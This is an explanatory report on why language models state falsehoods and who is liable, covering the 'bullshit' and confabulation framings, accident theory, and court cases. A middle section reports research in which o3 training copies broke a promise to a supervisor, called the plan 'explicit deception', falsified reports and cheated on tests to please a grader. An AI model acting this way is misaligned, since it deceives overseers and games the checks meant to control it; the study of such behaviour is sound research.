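In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted the liar, who pays attention to the truth to hide it, with the bullshitter, who does not care what the truth is. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt explains that bullshitters need not deceive people about the facts but do misrepresent what they are up to. The post introduces a 2024 article of the same name by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, who apply the idea to language models.

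"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to the truth, while hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. The paper argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit because ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to say anything true. If it has some, they come from its design, which aims at convincing text rather than accurate text.

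Hicks, Humphries and Slater acknowledge that a rock is also indifferent to the truth, but answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a sincere attempt to state facts. They are less confident that it produces hard bullshit. They compare ChatGPT's development to artificial selection, as in animal breeding, and argue that a function produced by selection is directed at something, much as an intention is. If the function of imitating human speech counts as an intention for this reason, ChatGPT intends to pass for an ordinary conversation partner. They acknowledge that this step depends on controversial views about minds.

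They argue that the word "hallucination" suggests a model misperceives the world, so people may expect it to improve once it has real sources. They expected sources to help little, because a model would use them only to make its text more convincing. Later results are mixed. In Hu and colleagues' test, putting the scientists' profiles in the prompt nearly eliminated errors, which the theory did not predict. In HalluHard, though, about a third of what models wrote still failed the check after a search, often because a real source did not support the claim. The phrase "convincing rather than accurate" describes that failure well.

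Fisher (2024) replies in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that language models can bullshit but need not if they have suitable guardrails. As with people, whether a model bullshits depends on how it is made. The evidence favors this view. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declined most of a set of factual questions that o4-mini nearly always answered. Calling everything both models write bullshit would hide this difference. Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply the word to true and false answers alike, so it cannot explain why a model gets one question right and another wrong.

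Their argument also relies mainly on pretraining, which rewards likely text whether or not it is true. Post-training often rewards answers that pass a check, and in those cases truth does influence what the model learns. "Indifferent to the truth" therefore fairly describes the pretraining penalty, but not every model after further training.

### Is it confabulation?

In medicine, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with false details without intending to deceive anyone. Some writers prefer the term to "hallucination" because it does not imply that a model perceives anything. It also leads us to expect that models will invent plausible details where their information runs out. The biography of the non-existent Wilson Brown and the famous paper wrongly credited to Andrej Karpathy both fit this pattern.

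The term "confabulation" fits less well when no information is missing, as in most of the errors on Hu and colleagues' scientist questions. Using it for these errors would lead a developer to supply facts the model already had. Farquhar and colleagues' narrower definition would also exclude a false date that a model repeats every time.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject the term "confabulation" because ChatGPT's function is not to report memories. They also argue that a false statement is not a malfunction, because the same process produces the true ones. That is correct at the level of picking tokens. But when the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku suppress a refusal even though the model lacks the answer, one can call this a failure of a particular mechanism without assuming that Claude remembers anything in the human sense.

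### Models that respond to what the grader wants

The descriptions so far attribute false answers to missing information or habit. That may not always be enough, because a model can carry a signal that its answer is unsupported and still give it, as happened with some of Nguyen and colleagues' unanswerable questions. This is not evidence of concealment, since the signal may have been too weak to change the output, though a person who went ahead despite such doubts would look at least reckless.

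Better evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research. They tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its output in training, and they call that dependence reward-seeking. A model that guesses because guesses have scored well in the past is not reward-seeking in this sense unless it also represents the grader and adjusts to it.

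In the test, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides describing a grader that prefers one way of writing code and users who prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies then write code the way their own grader supposedly likes it, the grader has more influence than the users.

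The documents had to mention both parties because, in early trials, a model that learned only what one party wanted tended to infer that the others wanted the same. The documents also never described AI systems acting on these preferences, since the models could have imitated that. Putting the information into training rather than the prompt made the models less likely to treat it as a test.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later copies favored the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little.

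In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
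| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late copy sided with the grader in both conditions. In one example, it called the plan "explicit deception" in its written reasoning before going ahead. Højmark and colleagues chose that example to illustrate the point, so it does not show how often the model reasoned this way. Even without the example, the percentages are hard to explain as a habit of breaking promises, because the task was the same and only the documents differed. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

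Describing the model in terms of goals is useful here because it helps predict how the model's behavior will change when the grader's supposed preferences change. This description need not imply that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a model treats approval as an end or as a means to something else. Similarly, "belief" can mean just learned information that guides the model's output.

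Højmark and colleagues' results show that training can produce reward-seeking, but not that reward-seeking causes hallucinations such as a false birthday. The copies were not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the tests involved code, promises and reports, not factual questions. The researchers also cannot rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favored one party.

### A guess, a habit or a deception

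A guess, a learned habit and a deception can all produce the same false answer, so telling them apart requires testing the model under different conditions. A model is guessing if it lacks the information and produces something plausible. It is following a learned habit if features of the question trigger a response that training has strengthened, whether or not that response now serves any purpose. It is deceiving only if it has the right information and gives a false answer that depends on what someone will believe or do as a result.

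| Change in conditions | Guess | Learned habit | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Answer often varies | Same response recurs | Wording may vary, but the effect on the reader is the same |
| Ask for the same fact in a neutral setting | Usually still wrong | Right if the trigger is gone | Right |
| Supply the missing fact | Usually corrects it | May or may not help | Little effect, since the model already had it |
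| Remove any advantage of misleading the reader | No change | No change | Falsehood stops or changes |

These are expectations rather than proofs, and no single row is enough. A model can repeat a guess at a low temperature, and Hu and colleagues' models answered correctly in a neutral setting but showed no sign of deception in the other settings. The last row matters most but is the hardest to test, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues found examples of models choosing what users wanted because the models expected evaluators to reward that choice.

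A model's written reasoning can help, but it is not reliable either. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model never mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, interfering with the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

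A habit can also resemble reward-seeking. A model may learn to mark difficult software tests as "skip" because that once raised its score, and keep doing so without representing a grader. In that case, changing what the model has learned about the grader should not affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues made such a change to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Its coding style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Training that rewarded cheating therefore seems to have taught the model more than a few fixed habits.

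Researchers could use the same method to study hallucination. They could train one copy of a model on documents describing a grader that rewards "I don't know" and users who always want an answer, train another copy on documents describing the reverse, and then ask both the same obscure questions. If the first copy declined far more often, some of the second copy's false answers would be reward-seeking. Kalai and colleagues' experiment with stated penalties cannot show this, because a model that abstains more when the prompt states a higher penalty may simply be following the instructions.

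## Finding causes and assigning responsibility when nobody intended the harm

An error with no goal behind it still has causes that someone could have removed, and often a victim who wants compensation. Safety engineers can study such errors, and courts can decide who pays for them, without settling whether a machine wants anything. Engineers have studied accidents for decades, and courts have ruled on liability for them for much longer.

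### Normal accidents

In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this accident in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. A system has interactive complexity if its parts affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It has tight coupling if each step quickly triggers the next, leaving little time to stop or improvise. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that no single broken part explains. He called such accidents "normal" because they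 are to be expected, even if they are rare.

Australia's Robodebt scheme was tightly coupled, since an unanswered letter could lead to income averaging, a debt and a deduction from someone's benefits. But it was not complex in Perrow's sense, because anyone who read the formula could predict the false debts. The harm from package names invented by AI models is closer to what Perrow called a normal accident. When a programmer installs a package that an attacker has registered under an invented name, the registry and the installer both work as designed.

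An organisation can loosen the coupling more easily than it can simplify a language model. Waiting two months before collecting a debt would give people time to object before they lost money, although it would not correct the amount. Perrow also warned that safeguards can add complexity. A second model that checks the first is one more part to understand, and it may make the same mistakes.

Critics point out that complexity and coupling are hard to measure, and that some organisations with both, such as air traffic control, have very good safety records. The theory is also more useful for identifying dangerous kinds of system than for finding what to change in a particular one.

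### Accidents as failures of control

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a method developed by MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is better suited to finding what to change. It treats safety as a matter of control, as with a thermostat that measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback about it and relies on a process model, its picture of the process's current state. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because the process model is wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island had a wrong picture of the valve because the light showed the command sent to it, not its actual position.

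Suppose a benefits agency uses a language model to summarise claims. The software arranges each file from oldest to newest and gives the model only the first 20 pages. One woman's file has 26 pages. Page 8 is a payslip, and page 24 is a letter from her employer confirming that the job has ended. The summary describes her as employed, so a caseworker stops her payment.

| Part of the analysis | In this case |
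|---|---|
| Safety constraint | The agency must not stop payments to people who are entitled to them |
| Controlled process | The payment of benefits |
| Controller | The caseworker, who can continue or stop a payment |
| Process model | She has a job, and the summary covers her whole file |
| Missing feedback | A notice that the model did not receive pages 21 to 26 |
| Unsafe action | Stopping her payment |

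No component has failed in the usual sense. The model accurately summarised the pages it received, the software kept to its page limit and the caseworker followed the agency's procedure. An investigator looking for a broken part would probably settle on the caseworker, who could have opened the file. An investigator using STAMP would also ask why stopping the payment seemed reasonable at the time.

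The same analysis applies one level up, where a manager controls how the agency uses the tool. The manager sees how many claims each caseworker completes in a day but not why people win their appeals. The manager's unsafe action is an omission, the failure to suspend the tool. Leveson's method also covers actions that come too early or too late, stop too soon, or go on too long.

Knowing the mechanism makes the error easier to find. Suppose the agency has 20,000 files, 1,000 of them are longer than 20 pages, and the missing pages would change the decision in 100 of those long files. A random check of 50 files from the whole set has a 22% chance of including at least one of those 100. A random check of 50 long files has a more than 99% chance.

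STAMP does not estimate how often an accident will happen or assign blame. Hindsight is also a danger, because an investigator who knows the outcome can attribute almost any accident to missing feedback. The analysis is more useful before the tool is in use, when the agency can still add a warning about unread pages.

### Systems that do not work

Both methods assume a system that works most of the time. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) dispute this assumption in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, writing that "deployed AI systems often do not work" and that debates about AI ethics tend to skip the question of whether a system does its job. For example, if a fraud detection tool cannot detect fraud, there is no need to weigh its benefits against its harms.

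They sorted known failures into types, which the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later adapted to general-purpose AI. All of them occur in cases of repeated error:

- Some tasks are impossible. A yearly income total does not contain the fortnightly amounts, so no program could have recovered them for Robodebt, however well its developers wrote it.
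- Engineering failures include bad design and missing safety features, such as the absent warning about unread pages.
- Failures after release include attacks and unexpected interactions, such as the registration of invented package names.
- Communication failures include exaggerated claims. Some suppliers of the legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested had promised "hallucination-free" citations.

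The argument is practical because it makes the seller show that the product works, as with a drug or a car. But a system can work as its makers claim and still cause harm. The American health-risk algorithm predicted costs accurately, but whether it worked depends on whether it was meant to predict costs or illness. An accurate hiring tool can also shut the same person out of every job. Raji and colleagues describe functionality as a necessary first step, which seems right.

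### Accident, misuse and structure

Researchers who study AI risk often divide it into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this division directs attention to the last step before the harm. They add a structural perspective, in which researchers also study how technology changes the incentives of people and organisations, and how those incentives shape the technology. One of their examples is AI that destabilises nuclear deterrence without any malfunction or misuse.

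When a model states a false birthday, the immediate failure is an accident, but the structural cause is leaderboards that reward guessing and so penalise developers whose models abstain. When two firms adopt the same hiring algorithm and their hires get worse, the cause is almost purely structural, because each firm made a sensible choice. Attackers who register package names that models have invented are misusing a technology, but the models' accidental errors create the opportunity.

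Robodebt fits none of these categories well. The program averaged incomes exactly as its designers intended, and most of the people involved were not trying to harm anyone. The expected savings were a structural cause, but officials had also received legal warnings. A discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* points out that harm can be unintended and still negligent, which places it between accident and misuse. Many repeated errors fall into this middle category once someone has reported them.

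### Responsibility for what a chatbot writes

Under negligence law, liability depends on whether a person or company harmed someone by failing to take the reasonable care they owed that person, regardless of what a machine intended.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot wrote that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after the trip. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

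The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, the information was misleading, the airline had been careless in giving it, relying on it was reasonable, and this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

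Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the result did not depend on it. The decision does not bind other courts and compensates only one passenger. Anyone else who relied on the same answer would have to bring a separate claim.

### Two defamation cases

Courts in Georgia and Munich reached opposite results on false statements about third parties. In the Georgia case, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely wrote that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. The court dismissed Walters's suit against OpenAI on 19 May 2025. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), one ground was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it could be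 wrong, according to the order quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025).

Walters also failed to show that the journalist had believed the summary or that OpenAI was at fault. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that the court refused to hold a developer liable merely because its model hallucinates. The weight the court gave to warnings is awkward, because the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed suggest that general notices do little to change how people use AI, so a warning may protect the developer more than the reader.

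The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled against Google on 28 May 2026. When someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, an AI Overview answered "yes" and described subscription traps and name changes. It cited a law firm's article that was about another company and did not mention the publisher. HalluHard would count this as a hallucination.

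The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because the overview combined and evaluated sources in new words, so Google could not rely on the legal protection search engines have for other people's content. Google argued that users know they must check AI answers against the links. The court replied that the overview was complete in itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, and that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check everything.

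The court required no proof of fault, but it ordered Google only to stop making most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Under German law, a claim for damages would generally still require fault. The publisher had also notified Google of the problem on 2 February 2026, and reported that a search eight days later still produced a similar text. The injunction is interim, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal.

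### Discrimination by effect

American employment law also covers disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group without anyone intending it. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which supplies recruiting tools, and says every application failed. The court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claim, according to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. In July 2024 it also accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers, even though it does not hire anyone for them.

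Mobley has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that Workday's recommendation system could count as one policy affecting all of them, even if employers gave its results different weight. When courts treat a repeated error as one practice, thousands of people can share the cost of proving its effect. Most of them will never sue if each decision has to be challenged separately.

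More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit against Workday. On 10 November 2026 the company asked the court to break up the group and refuse wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which draws on the filings. Workday argues that customers switch on and configure its features themselves, and that there is no evidence that the software scored most of those who joined. It adds that applicants reported the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that did not. That comparison is weak by itself, because most applications fail with or without software. The hiring data contains no ages, however, which is a problem for the plaintiffs. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated.

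### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Product liability depends on whether a product was defective, not on whether its maker was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product, except non-commercial free and open-source software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so no product was yet subject to it in early December. The original date was 9 December, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed it. EU countries have until 9 December to adopt national laws implementing the directive, and Germany's takes effect that day, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

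Older products stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them. A new version of a language model could count as such a modification if it makes the product more dangerous and changes its performance in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning after release. It is unclear how they will apply these criteria to hallucination. A maker could argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, but that is less convincing for a tool sold to summarise medical records.

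The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be very difficult with billions of parameters, so the directive eases the burden:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.
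- If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- If proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, it is enough to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The maker can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that will hardly help with a failure as well documented as hallucination. A third party's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the victim, so if a summary names the wrong drug and a doctor fails to notice, the maker remains fully liable to the patient.

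The main limit is the kind of harm the directive covers:

| Harm from an AI error | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury after a summary names the wrong drug | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Medically recognised psychological harm after a false debt | Possibly |
| Loss of private data | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Money paid towards a false debt | No |
| A damaged reputation or a rejected job application | No |

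The psychological harm is only a possible case because the product must have been supplied or used commercially, which may exclude software an agency writes for itself. Victims of the other harms can still use national law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers disagree about whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI.

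### Does "the system made an error" excuse anyone?

A serious objection to describing these failures without attributing goals to the system is that it can obscure human responsibility. An official who explains that "the system made an error" has not named anyone who approved the system, ignored a warning or kept it running. If the machine has no intentions and nobody else intended the harm, the harm can seem to be nobody's fault.

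In *Moffatt*, however, the excuse depended on giving the machine more agency. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal instead treated the chatbot as part of a website, which left the airline responsible. Connecticut has since written a similar principle into law. Since 1 October 2026, employers there cannot use their reliance on automated tools as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

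Calling a harm an accident need not excuse anyone either. In the discussion of accident and misuse, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah finds "structural" more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That is a fair warning about the term, but people also set the incentives, as when someone chose to measure the benefits agency's caseworkers by the number of claims they completed.

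An explanation that attributes no goals to the system must still identify the people who could have prevented the error. In the benefits case, the designer chose the page limit and gave no warning of it. The manager introduced the tool without testing it on long files, then left it running while people won appeals. The caseworker made the decision but had no sign that pages were missing. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame falls on the person closest to an automated system, even one with little control over it. Blame should depend on what each person knew or could easily have found out, and on what they could have changed.

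Sometimes nobody is seriously at fault because several people each made a small, understandable mistake, but the woman who lost her benefit still needs the money. Liability without fault can compensate a victim in such a case, but the new directive would not cover her missed payments, so she would have to rely on an appeal or national law.
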